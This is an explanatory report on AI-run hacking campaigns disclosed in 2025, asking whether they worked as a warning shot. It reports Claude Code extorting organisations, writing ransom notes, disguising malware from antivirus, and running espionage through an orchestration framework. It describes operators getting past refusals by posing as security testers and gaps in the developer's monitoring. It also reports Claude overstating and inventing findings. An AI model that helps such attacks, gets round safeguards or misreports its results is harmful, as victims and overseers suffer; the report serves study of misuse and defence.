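# AI-orchestrated hacking campaigns disclosed in 2025, and whether they worked as a warning

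## What is a warning shot, and what must one know about AI and hacking to judge one?

In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the owners, targeting at least 17 organisations. In November the company reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against roughly thirty companies and government agencies, leaving most of the hands-on work to the AI. Both times Anthropic predicted more such attacks. Whether the two disclosures worked as a warning shot depends on whether they led people who could do something about AI-run hacking to act soon enough.

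Anthropic labelled the first operation GTG-2002 and the second GTG-1002. Plainer names are the extortion campaign and the espionage campaign.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a break-in to someone else's computer network, and it usually happens in stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and which have known weaknesses. The attacker then gains first access to one machine by exploiting a flaw in its software or logging in with a stolen or guessed password.

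That machine seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker collects the passwords and keys on it, tries them on neighbouring machines and works towards an account with administrator's rights. Security people call this spread from machine to machine "lateral movement". Once the attacker has found the databases and mailboxes that matter, they copy the data out of the network, a step called exfiltration. Somebody then has to sort through the stolen data to find what is valuable.

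The last stage depends on the motive. Criminals want money, and many use ransomware, software that scrambles the victim's files until the victim pays. The operator of the extortion campaign threatened to publish the data instead of scrambling it. Spies want continued access, so they leave a back door, a hidden way of getting in again, and make no demands. The motive also affects how much evidence there is, because a ransom note alerts a company to the break-in, but a company may never find a spy in its network, and may well keep quiet if it does.

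Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the full version of the August disclosure, describes five phases that roughly match these stages. Anthropic's full November report describes six, beginning with the choice of target and ending with notes for whoever takes over the stolen access. When somebody claims an AI "carried out" an attack, it helps to ask which stages the AI handled and who decided to move from one to the next.

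### Coding agents

A chatbot gives advice. Someone who asks it about a weakness in a server still has to type the commands, read the error messages, work out what went wrong and ask again. The person's skill and patience limit how useful the advice is.

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code and uses other software tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, repeating this until it finishes the job or a person steps in. Claude Code is a coding agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and works in the terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. It is meant for building and repairing software, but the process of running a program, seeing it fail, changing something and trying again also works for probing someone else's server.

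Anthropic said the espionage campaign relied on three features of AI models that had barely existed a year earlier: general capability, above all in coding; the ability to run in loops with only occasional human input; and access to tools, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. An attacker can then build an orchestration framework around such a model. This software splits a large job into tasks, assigns them, tracks progress and starts the next stage. A person no longer has to give the agent each task, and several agents can work on several targets at once.

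Uplift is the usual word for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic claimed in August that people with few technical skills could now do things that used to take years of training, and, separately, that a single operator could have the impact of a whole criminal team. The first claim, if true, would mean more attackers, and the second would mean more victims per attacker. Neither follows from the share of the work that the AI did, since a skilled hacker may give an agent nine tenths of a job that ordinary scripts would have done nearly as well.

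### What a developer can see, and what others can check

Claude runs on remote servers rather than the user's own computer, so Anthropic can examine what a customer asks for, which commands the agent issues and what comes back. There is too much traffic for staff to read it all, so the company screens it with classifiers, automated tools that flag or block suspicious use, and a team of human investigators looks into the worrying cases. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, using both methods, it had found and banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

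Some signs that an AI is running an attack appear in the pattern of use across many requests. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic inferred that the AI was working largely alone partly from its speed, which peaked at several operations a second. The other evidence was a mismatch between the data going into the model and the text coming out, which suggested that the model was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

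A developer has only a partial view of hacking done with AI. Anthropic can observe Claude but not other companies' models. It learns about a victim's network mostly through what the agent reports, and it admitted in its November report that Claude frequently overstated its findings. Much hacking also resembles legitimate work, since testers paid to probe a company's defences send many of the same requests as thieves. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay against waiting for a disaster before acting, lists further gaps in connection with engineered pandemics, all of which apply to hacking too. The developer may not keep the relevant conversations, or may prefer to conceal them. The attacker may spread the work over several accounts and models, or choose a model that nobody monitors. Developers can disclose only the campaigns they happen to catch, so nobody can infer the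 total number from their disclosures.

Outsiders who want to check such a disclosure usually look for indicators of compromise, technical traces that others can use to tell whether the same attacker hit them. Examples are an internet address the attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Defenders use indicators to identify, trace and block attacks, as Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues explain in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (2023), published by the body that sets the internet's technical standards. If a company publishes its indicators, any network administrator can search old logs for them. Sharing them privately with authorities and partners protects the partners but gives outsiders nothing to test. Anthropic said in August that it had shared technical indicators with the relevant authorities.

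Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who was behind an intrusion. Investigators compare the attackers' tools, infrastructure, targets and habits with those of known groups. Attackers can imitate one another, so the confidence level is part of the finding. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group behind the espionage campaign was Chinese and state-sponsored. Either that attribution or the account of what the AI did could be wrong while the other was right.

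### Warning shots and fire alarms

In this report, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm, reveals a larger danger to come, and gives people a chance to act before that danger arrives. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in a public guide to AI risk, gives an example from outside AI, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The accident was a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear power.

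The best-known doubt about warning shots predates the term's use in AI safety. Yudkowsky wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) in response to people who proposed to start worrying about human-level AI once it was visibly close. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought the students with the actors were more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire, and took the others' calm as evidence that they were safe.

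A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody loses face by walking out. It works even though it is poor evidence of fire, weaker than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because each sign is "always going to be arguable" and specialists will argue about it. He added that even insiders misjudge how near a technology is. Three years before he oversaw a uranium chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that one was impossible.

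His subject was the arrival of human-level AI, and an intrusion with identifiable victims is much more concrete. The social half of his argument still applies. A security chief or an official who reads a developer's report about its own product will check whether colleagues take it seriously. One reader of the essay objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, which suggests that preparation could make up for an ambiguous signal.

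AISafety.info credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the first use of "warning shot" in the AI safety literature. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a world where people know that their automated systems sometimes fail badly but cannot agree on how bad the risk is, and so may not respond until there is a clear warning shot. He added that if people are good at stopping small failures early, the medium-sized ones that might alarm everyone may never happen. The same problem applies to misuse, because a developer that bans a hacker quickly has less damage to report.

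Later writers disagreed about how much an event must do to count as a warning shot. Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020) required it to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been dismissing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. One reply called this a high bar that COVID-19 would probably not meet as a warning about worse pandemics. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry instead requires a global catastrophe and uses "warning sign" for anything that only raises concern, though it notes that people use the two terms interchangeably. AISafety.info describes a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow one, which requires disaster.

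Neither campaign comes close to meeting the strictest of these definitions, though both meet the loosest if they worry anyone. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* (2026) falls between these, counting cyber-attacks among the "proto-warning shots" that have already shaped debate without being catastrophes. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also cites the espionage campaign, but only as a precedent for the event it describes, an AI-aided attack that cuts off a service people depend on.

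Defining a warning shot by its effect also makes it pointless to ask whether one worked, because an event that changed no minds would not count as a warning shot. It seems better to define it by what the event reveals and to treat the response as a separate question.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for their own ends, while misalignment is harm from an AI system pursuing ends its developers and users did not intend. Researchers commonly list the two separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists extinction from a misaligned system and misuse by malicious actors as different dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates cyber offence from both sudden and gradual loss of control.

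Anthropic describes both campaigns as misuse, meaning that people chose to attack and used the agent to do it. Most remedies for misuse either target the attackers or protect their victims, by spotting and banning accounts, blocking suspect requests, and repairing the flaws that attackers exploit. These remedies do little about a system that behaves harmfully without a malicious user. Making a model obey its user perfectly would not prevent misuse either, and would, if anything, make the model more useful to an attacker.

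The two dangers overlap because an agent that can break into a network for a criminal also has the skills to break into one without being asked, whatever might lead it to do so. People can therefore disagree about what an incident of misuse is a warning of. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, anticipates that after a terrorist used an AI system to cause a disaster, developers might conclude that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands and continue their work even faster.

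### Five tests

Five tests determine whether the 2025 disclosures worked as a warning shot. The first two concern the event, and the other three concern the response.

1. **The event was real and correctly described.** The break-ins have to have happened, and the AI has to have done roughly what Anthropic said it did. An exaggerated report can still move people, but then it is a false alarm with good results. Evidence from victims, governments or rival developers counts for more here than repetition of Anthropic's own account.

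2. **It pointed to a larger danger.** Crime reports appear every day without warning of anything beyond themselves. It helps if somebody has said beforehand what the danger would look like. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method for this from intelligence agencies, which separates potential indicators (behaviour that would in theory signal trouble) from actual indications (documented cases of it). Anthropic's forecast that such attacks would multiply is one that later events can bear out or refute. A forecast about AI systems escaping control is much harder to test against a case of misuse.

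3. **People able to act saw it and believed it.** That means AI developers, including Anthropic's competitors, along with governments and those who defend networks. Press coverage shows that they had the chance to see it. Belief is harder to establish, and in public it depends partly on what everyone else appears to believe.

4. **They acted differently because of it.** This is the most demanding of the five, since it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. A law already in draft or a safeguard already in development does not count merely because it appeared afterwards. Good evidence would be a decision that cites the disclosures, or a visible departure from an earlier plan. Timing alone proves little in a period when new models and new attacks kept arriving.

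5. **They acted in time.** The action has to come before the larger harm, and early enough to reduce it. For a single catastrophe that is a yes-or-no matter. Hacking gets worse by degrees, so a measure may come too late for the first wave of victims and still spare later ones, and the verdict depends on how quickly attackers took up the same methods.

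## What was the extortion campaign disclosed in August 2025?

A single criminal ran the extortion campaign, using Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it. In its full August report, Anthropic said the attacks had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, among them health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker also took data from a defence contractor and a financial institution. Ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally higher.

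In the shorter announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the attacker had "targeted" 17 organisations, but neither wording means that all 17 lost data or received a demand. Anthropic named no victims and did not say whether anyone paid.

The dates are also a little unclear. In August, Anthropic wrote of attacks in "just the last month", but in November it dated the findings to June 2025. If June is right, the "last month" was probably the month before investigators discovered the operation, and the public learned of it about two months after the discovery.

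### From the first scan to the ransom note

The operator chose victims opportunistically, using Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN gateways, the machines through which employees connect to an office network from outside, for vulnerabilities. Claude Code then sorted the results by country and type of technology. Attackers have long run scans like this with ordinary scripts, so this stage alone shows little about what AI added.

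Inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important machines, such as databases and the servers that control logins, and collected passwords. Anthropic called this "real-time assistance" and said the agent gave guidance on gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines on the network. That sounds like a human operator at the keyboard asking the agent for advice. But Anthropic also said in the same report that Claude had performed hands-on operations itself, so it apparently did both.

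The operator also needed tools that antivirus software would not recognise. Claude Code disguised an existing program and wrote new code that did the same job. When the first disguises failed, it supplied others. Anthropic concluded that attacks could now adapt to defences in real time. Malware writers have long reworked code that antivirus software catches, but an agent can do it within the same session, for someone who might not know how.

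The attacker then took social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by American arms-export controls, and Claude Code sorted thousands of records by how they could be used to make money. The sorting may have mattered more than the break-ins. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how criminals use AI, argues that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because they cannot easily automate the boring work of administration and cashing out. Reading a victim's accounts to find out how much they can pay is that kind of work.

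Claude then used the stolen financial data to set the ransom. It wrote a separate note for each victim, quoting exact financial figures and staff numbers and threatening trouble with the regulators of the victim's industry. The notes appeared when victims' machines started up. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose in steps.

Claude also drew up what the report calls "profit plans", which compared ways of making money from each theft. The operator could blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals or target the individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic's staff wrote an illustrative plan in which those individuals are an organisation's major donors. The other sample notes and instructions in Anthropic's account are also simulations, so readers cannot see what the operator typed or what Claude wrote back.

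### Who decided what

Anthropic said Claude made decisions that an extortionist would normally make: how best to get into a network, which data to take, how much to demand and how to word the threat. It did not say how often the operator overruled Claude, or whether the operator sent the ransom notes as Claude wrote them.

The operator had already made the larger choices, which were to extort the victims and to threaten to publish their data instead of encrypting it. The operator also gave Claude a standing guide that listed preferred attack methods and ranked targets by priority. Anthropic described it as only a guide, which left both tactical and strategic decisions to Claude. Even so, writing such a guide requires knowing how an intrusion works. In both this campaign and the later espionage campaign, the operators got past Claude's refusals by presenting their work as legitimate security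 testing.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in remarks excerpted by the security news site OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both can be true if Claude worked on every stage while a person directed it. But the emphasis shifted from Claude's role to the humans' role, and each emphasis suited what Anthropic was announcing at the time. The extortion campaign was the main news in August, but by November it was the older case that made the espionage campaign look like an escalation.

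It is also unclear how the operator first got in. Anthropic said in November that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs. Claude's scans may have found the way in, or the operator may already have had working logins, as one of the simulated examples implies. If the operator had logins, Claude would have played a smaller part, since it would have started from inside the network.

Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", a play on "vibe coding", which the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, defines vibe coding as building software by telling an AI model what to make, without looking at the code it produces. "Vibe hacking" was already in use by June, when LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) credited it to a writer at Wired and applied it to AI-aided attacks in general, by novices and experts alike.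 Anthropic used the term more narrowly, to mean using coding agents to carry out operations on victims' networks. The name fits this operator badly because it suggests an amateur, while Anthropic's announcement calls the person a "sophisticated cybercriminal".

The campaign was new mainly in how much of the work one person could do. Criminals were already breaking in through VPN gateways, stealing data and threatening to publish it. But until now they have tended to specialise, according to the Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime. Some break in and sell the access, some write malware and others handle the stolen data. This operator did all of it with an AI agent, apparently against many organisations within weeks.

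Using AI on live networks was also rare. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in the year to March 2026, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware but only 54 had used it for lateral movement. Those 54 scored well above average on the company's measure of risk. None of this measures uplift, because Anthropic did not estimate how many victims the same person could have reached with ordinary tools.

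### How Anthropic found the operator, and what it did

Anthropic found the operator through what it called ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for abuse without waiting for an automated alert. So its routine screening had apparently missed an operation that affected 17 organisations.

The same report describes a case where automation worked. In October 2024, a North Korean group known for spreading malware through fake job offers opened four accounts. Anthropic's systems banned two of them before the group had typed anything, and the group abandoned the others. The group had used internet addresses and domains that other security companies had already published. Nobody had published comparable information about the extortionist, as far as the report shows, and the useful signs were in their requests to Claude.

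Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity. It also worked on a second detection method so that its standard enforcement system would catch similar behaviour. It shared technical indicators with partners and the authorities. These measures were sensible, but they all came after the thefts, and the bans and detection tools could protect only against people using Claude.

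### The campaign against Vietnam

Another case, which the report covers in a single page, may have done more damage. For nine months, an attacker whom Anthropic judged to be Chinese used Claude in a campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. The attacker appeared to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic thought the attacker was probably gathering intelligence. It based the attribution on the attacker's methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, and did not say how confident it was.

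It is unclear how far the attacker got. In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned only "an attempt to compromise" Vietnamese telecommunications, a weaker claim than the one in the full report. The Japan Times followed the full report and wrote that the attacker had used Claude to compromise the providers.

Anthropic stressed the range of the attacker's requests. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, sorts their methods into 14 tactics, such as reconnaissance, lateral movement and exfiltration. The attacker used Claude for 12 of them. But Guru and colleagues later found that the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with how dangerous it was. Some accounts that they rated low-risk had used more than 30 techniques, as many as the group behind the espionage campaign.

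Anthropic described Claude as an assistant that served as technical adviser, programmer and analyst. It wrote tools to scan Vietnamese internet addresses, helped crack passwords, and analysed reconnaissance results to plan the next moves. The attacker already knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, and seems to have run the campaign personally. Claude mostly wrote code and gave advice in this campaign, whereas in the extortion campaign it acted on victims' networks and made choices about them.

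This was therefore ordinary espionage, probably done faster. It was new for skilled spies to find a commercial American model useful at almost every step and to keep using it for months. Manual threat hunting uncovered this case too. Anthropic responded by adding monitoring, building new detection systems and passing intelligence to the authorities.

### The ransomware seller

In the third case, the person using Claude sold ransomware to others and did not carry out a break-in. The seller, who was in the United Kingdom and whom Anthropic labelled GTG-5004, had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400. For $800 the buyer also got a console for managing victims, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller said the products were for education and research only.

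Claude wrote and repaired the code. Anthropic thought the seller could not have programmed the encryption or the measures for avoiding detection without Claude. Claude did not choose victims or enter anyone's network. If the product worked, the harm would have come later, through buyers Anthropic could not see. Anthropic reported no attack that used the product.

The price was not unusual. Sophos' *‘Junk gun’ ransomware*, an investigation by a British security company, found 19 cheap varieties of ransomware on four criminal forums between June 2023 and February 2024, with a median price of $375. Most were crude, and only three of the adverts mentioned deleting the backup copies that Windows keeps, which is standard practice among established gangs. Anthropic listed that feature in the British seller's product, along with defences against analysis, which few of the cheap kits advertised. Claude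 may therefore have helped a novice sell something better than most cheap kits for not much more money. However, a list of features is weak evidence of quality, and Anthropic published no independent test.

Unskilled people had already made ransomware with AI before this case. The Global Initiative points to FunkSec, a group with apparently limited ability that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang in 2024. The security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of its code. The present case is interesting mainly because the seller depended on Claude, which supports Anthropic's claim that people with few skills can now do work that once took years of training. The extortion campaign gives that claim little support, since its operator seems to have been capable already.

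The British seller's case shows that a novice can do this, but evidence from criminal forums suggests that few did up to early 2026. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found that criminals were not widely using AI to overcome a lack of skill. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts, while people who could already program used AI to check errors and look things up. The study left out organised crime and state hackers, so its findings have little bearing on the Vietnam campaign, but it did cover the kind of place where the British seller traded.

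Another case in the August report fits that pattern better. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but relied on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The submissions came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which suggested that someone was already using the malware.

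### The first reactions

The press quickly picked up the disclosure. The Japan Times led with the word "unprecedented" and repeated Anthropic's point that one person could now work like a whole criminal team. The BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* emphasised that Claude had written code for the attacks, but understated its part in carrying them out. In the same article, Alina Timofeeva, an adviser on cyber-crime and AI, said the time needed to exploit weaknesses was "shrinking rapidly", while the journalist Geoff White said, in effect, that AI was not yet creating new crime waves and that many ransomware attacks still began with phishing emails and unpatched software.

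The Standard's *Vibe hacking puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* reports that Rodrigue Le Bayon, who runs the emergency response team at Orange Cyberdefense, expected AI to produce more victims by helping existing attackers get more done. He did not expect a whole new population of hackers. His view fits the extortion campaign well, but it doesn't account for the ransomware seller.

Some specialists took the disclosure seriously within days. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, called the campaign "scary" and a significant improvement on what had been possible a few years earlier. A reader commented on the post that AI companies often oversell their agents by advertising how dangerous they are, and that Anthropic had been vague about what its agent did in this case.

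The consumer group Public Citizen wanted Congress to act. In *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, the group's technology advocate J.B. Branch called for enforceable safeguards and warned that criminals worldwide now had "a playbook to follow". The group also said the hacker had extorted at least 17 companies, a stronger claim than Anthropic had made.

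## What was the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025?

In mid-September 2025, weeks after publishing its August report, Anthropic detected another group using Claude Code to break into networks. The group wanted intelligence rather than money, and it had built software that let Claude do most of the hands-on work while its members checked in occasionally. Anthropic announced the espionage campaign on 13 November.

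Nearly everything the public knows about the operation comes from Anthropic, which published a full report of thirteen pages. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests how Anthropic's models could be misused, added details in sworn testimony to Congress on 17 December. The official hearing record is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The three accounts agree on the outline, as expected from a single company, but differ in how much they emphasize human involvement.

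### Operators, framework, agents and tools

The operators chose the targets and made the main decisions. Anthropic estimated that they contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort and that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though outside experts have questioned this split. Anthropic did not say how many operators there were, but it mentioned notes that let one operator take over from another, so there was probably more than one.

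The operators used Claude through an orchestration framework. An operator entered a target and the framework started the attack. Work on a network could stop and resume days later without anyone having to tell Claude what had already happened. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the system to build.

The framework ran many copies of Claude Code at the same time. One might scan for weaknesses while another tested passwords or pulled records from a database. Copies working on different targets kept their information separate.

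It is hard to tell how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic described Claude in one sentence as the orchestrator, which broke attacks into tasks for other instances, and in another as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system. Probably some instances planned and others carried out the plans, while conventional code kept track of progress. Such code can also keep a list of jobs and start the next one, so it may have done some of the coordination credited to Claude.

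The hacking tools were mostly common open-source programs that professional testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework connected Claude to them through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic found that the group had focused its programming on joining these tools together and had relied little on custom malware. Anthropic concluded that the method could spread quickly because most of the components were freely available. Klein's remark about the framework suggests slower spread, at least in the short term, because the group had to build the most difficult component itself.

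### The six phases

The human operators chose the targets with little help from Claude. The first targets were large technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators falsely claimed to be doing security testing, as the extortionist had.

**Reconnaissance.** Claude then examined several targets at once, cataloguing their machines, services and login systems and looking for weak points. Anthropic said Claude found hundreds of services with almost no guidance. In one network that the group penetrated, Claude mapped the internal layout and identified the databases and other valuable systems. The first human approval came at the end of this phase. Klein said Claude returned a list of its findings and did not try to break in until a human had reviewed it.

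Anthropic gave an example, with timings, of how Claude found and exploited a flaw. Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. It researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote code to do so, checked that the code worked and wrote a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack, after which Claude broke in and started exploring the internal network. Claude's work took between one and four hours, and the operator's took between two and ten minutes.

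The operator's approval came later than the phrase "human authorisation" suggests. Claude apparently had to try its attack code on the target and wait for a signal back to check that it worked. The operator therefore approved the break-in itself, after Claude had begun probing the target with that code.

Claude collected passwords, keys and certificates from the systems it could reach, tried them on others, and worked out which systems each one opened. Anthropic described the human check on this phase in two ways. In its overview, it said operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move between systems. In its account of the phase, it said they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second description is right, Claude could spread through the less sensitive parts of a network without human approval.

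**Collecting data.** Anthropic thought Claude worked most independently at this stage. In a second timed example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the account details and scrambled passwords, and identified the most powerful accounts. It also created a hidden account so that the group could return. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them by their value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving what to exfiltrate.

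In that example the download comes before the approval, so it is unclear what the operator could still have prevented. In its ATT&CK entry on the campaign, MITRE treats the download as gathering data in one place before exfiltration. If that reading is right, a person still decided what left the victim's network.

Claude kept notes throughout, without needing anyone's approval, on the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and the methods that had worked. The notes helped operators resume an interrupted attack or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams once the first intrusion had served its purpose.

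Anthropic estimated on its news page that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". By "campaign" the company presumably meant the attack on a single target, since it counted about thirty in the whole operation. That would make 120 to 180 decisions if every attack had run its full course, and fewer in practice because most failed. In *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that the balance was shifting towards automation but that human orchestration "still anchors key elements".

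### What the group achieved

The group tried to get into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that most of the attempts had failed. Some coverage reported the attempts as successes. CyberScoop's article, though otherwise careful about the operation's limits, opens by saying the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations.

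Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successful intrusions. Checking them was important because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, but the company did not explain how it had done so. It named no victims, though it said the confirmed ones included major technology corporations and government agencies.

It also did not identify any American victim. Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack on US organisations, but Graham's written statement describes the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well have been American, but the published evidence does not show whether any were.

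Anthropic was also vague about the losses. It reported that Claude had taken login details, system configurations and "sensitive operational data", and had searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information, but it gave no quantities. For the victims, the back doors may have been worse than the first theft. Banning the attackers from Claude would not close hidden accounts on the victims' servers, which other teams could have used without AI. Removing the intruders depended on Anthropic warning the victims and on the victims searching their networks.

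Graham testified that the campaign applied existing attack techniques at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. MITRE filed nearly all of the group's activity under standard headings, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting a public-facing application and using valid accounts. This supports Graham's claim that the techniques were not new, but it does not confirm that the events took place, because MITRE's entry relies on Anthropic's own account.

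The group's gain was in labour. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people. Graham, in what he called a preliminary estimate, compared Claude's contribution to a ten-person team under one human manager. Neither man explained how he reached his figure. The estimates also leave out the time spent building the framework, which a group would recover only by attacking many targets.

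Claude's mistakes reduced the gain. It claimed to have obtained passwords, but they did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it also sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" made up data. The shorter news page understates these problems by mentioning only occasional ones.

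Anthropic said these errors forced the operators to check every claimed result carefully, which it considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That is hard to reconcile with its two timed examples, because two to ten minutes is not long to check the findings of an agent that invents passwords. The operators may have tested the results elsewhere, where Anthropic could not see them, or simply let some attacks fail. With thirty targets, they could tolerate many failures, since a false lead that wastes Claude's time matters much less than one that wastes a trained hacker's.

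### Detection, investigation and disclosure

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". The detection came in mid-September, so the first confirmed attacks probably date from the first half of that month. The group must have started work on its framework earlier, and may have carried out earlier attacks that Anthropic could not confirm.

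The New York Times pointed out that Anthropic did not disclose in its report how it had become aware of the attack. A month later, Graham said that one of the company's several automated systems for detecting suspicious activity had raised an alert, and that people began investigating immediately. These systems include classifiers and YARA rules, which are written patterns for recognising known kinds of malicious material. Graham did not say which system raised the alert.

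Anthropic did better at detecting this campaign than the extortion campaign, which its routine screening had apparently missed. It began developing a new classifier after the extortion case. If that classifier detected the espionage, the first campaign helped to limit the second, but Anthropic has not said that it did.

Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the attackers had worked hard to avoid it, using a private network to disguise where their traffic came from and spreading the work across many accounts, so that the pattern was visible only when somebody looked at the accounts together. The answer is reasonable, but two weeks is a long time for an operation this fast. Anthropic's two timed examples add up to between three and ten hours of Claude's work, so even allowing for the other phases, the group had time to get through many targets before anybody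 noticed.

The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active for part of that period. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the huge amount of data the case generated. Anthropic later shared technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it had agreements to exchange such information, but did not publish them. Klein told CyberScoop that the company was sharing them "within private circles".

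The announcement came on 13 November, about seven weeks after the investigation ended in late September. Anthropic did not explain the gap. The organisations it had notified could act during that time, but other potential targets did not know that anyone was attacking in this way.

The day after its announcement, Anthropic corrected a claim on the news page that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at its peak. It changed the wording to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the error at the foot of the page. The original claim had overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more. The full report already gave the lower rate, so somebody seems to have made the mistake when summarising it. Several requests a second is still faster than a person can type, but it is much less startling, particularly for a group running many instances at once.

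### The case for Chinese state sponsorship

Anthropic said in November that it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group carried out the campaign, but it gave no reasons in its report. Klein gave some in the CyberScoop interview, and Graham gave Congress a similar list.

Their most important evidence was technical. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and Graham pointed to the network the group had used to disguise its access to Claude. Such evidence can be strong, because these networks are expensive to build and groups tend to reuse them, but outsiders can't examine it. CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown, so the overlaps evidently weren't enough to identify it as one that already had a name.

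The choice of targets also suggested that China was responsible. Klein thought it fitted the goals of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. But many governments would like to read the files of technology companies and foreign ministries, so the targets alone were not enough to identify the culprit.

The operators mostly worked from nine to six Chinese time, took lunch breaks and did not work at weekends, which suggests salaried employees rather than criminals or hobbyists. But those are also working hours in Singapore and Taiwan, and operators elsewhere could keep them to appear Chinese. A pause during a Chinese holiday would narrow the possibilities. Klein mentioned one such pause and Graham spoke of national holidays, but neither named a date. China's National Day break starts on 1 October, after the period Anthropic's chronology seems to cover,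 so it is unclear which holiday they meant. CyberScoop called these details circumstantial, and Klein said there was further evidence he could not reveal.

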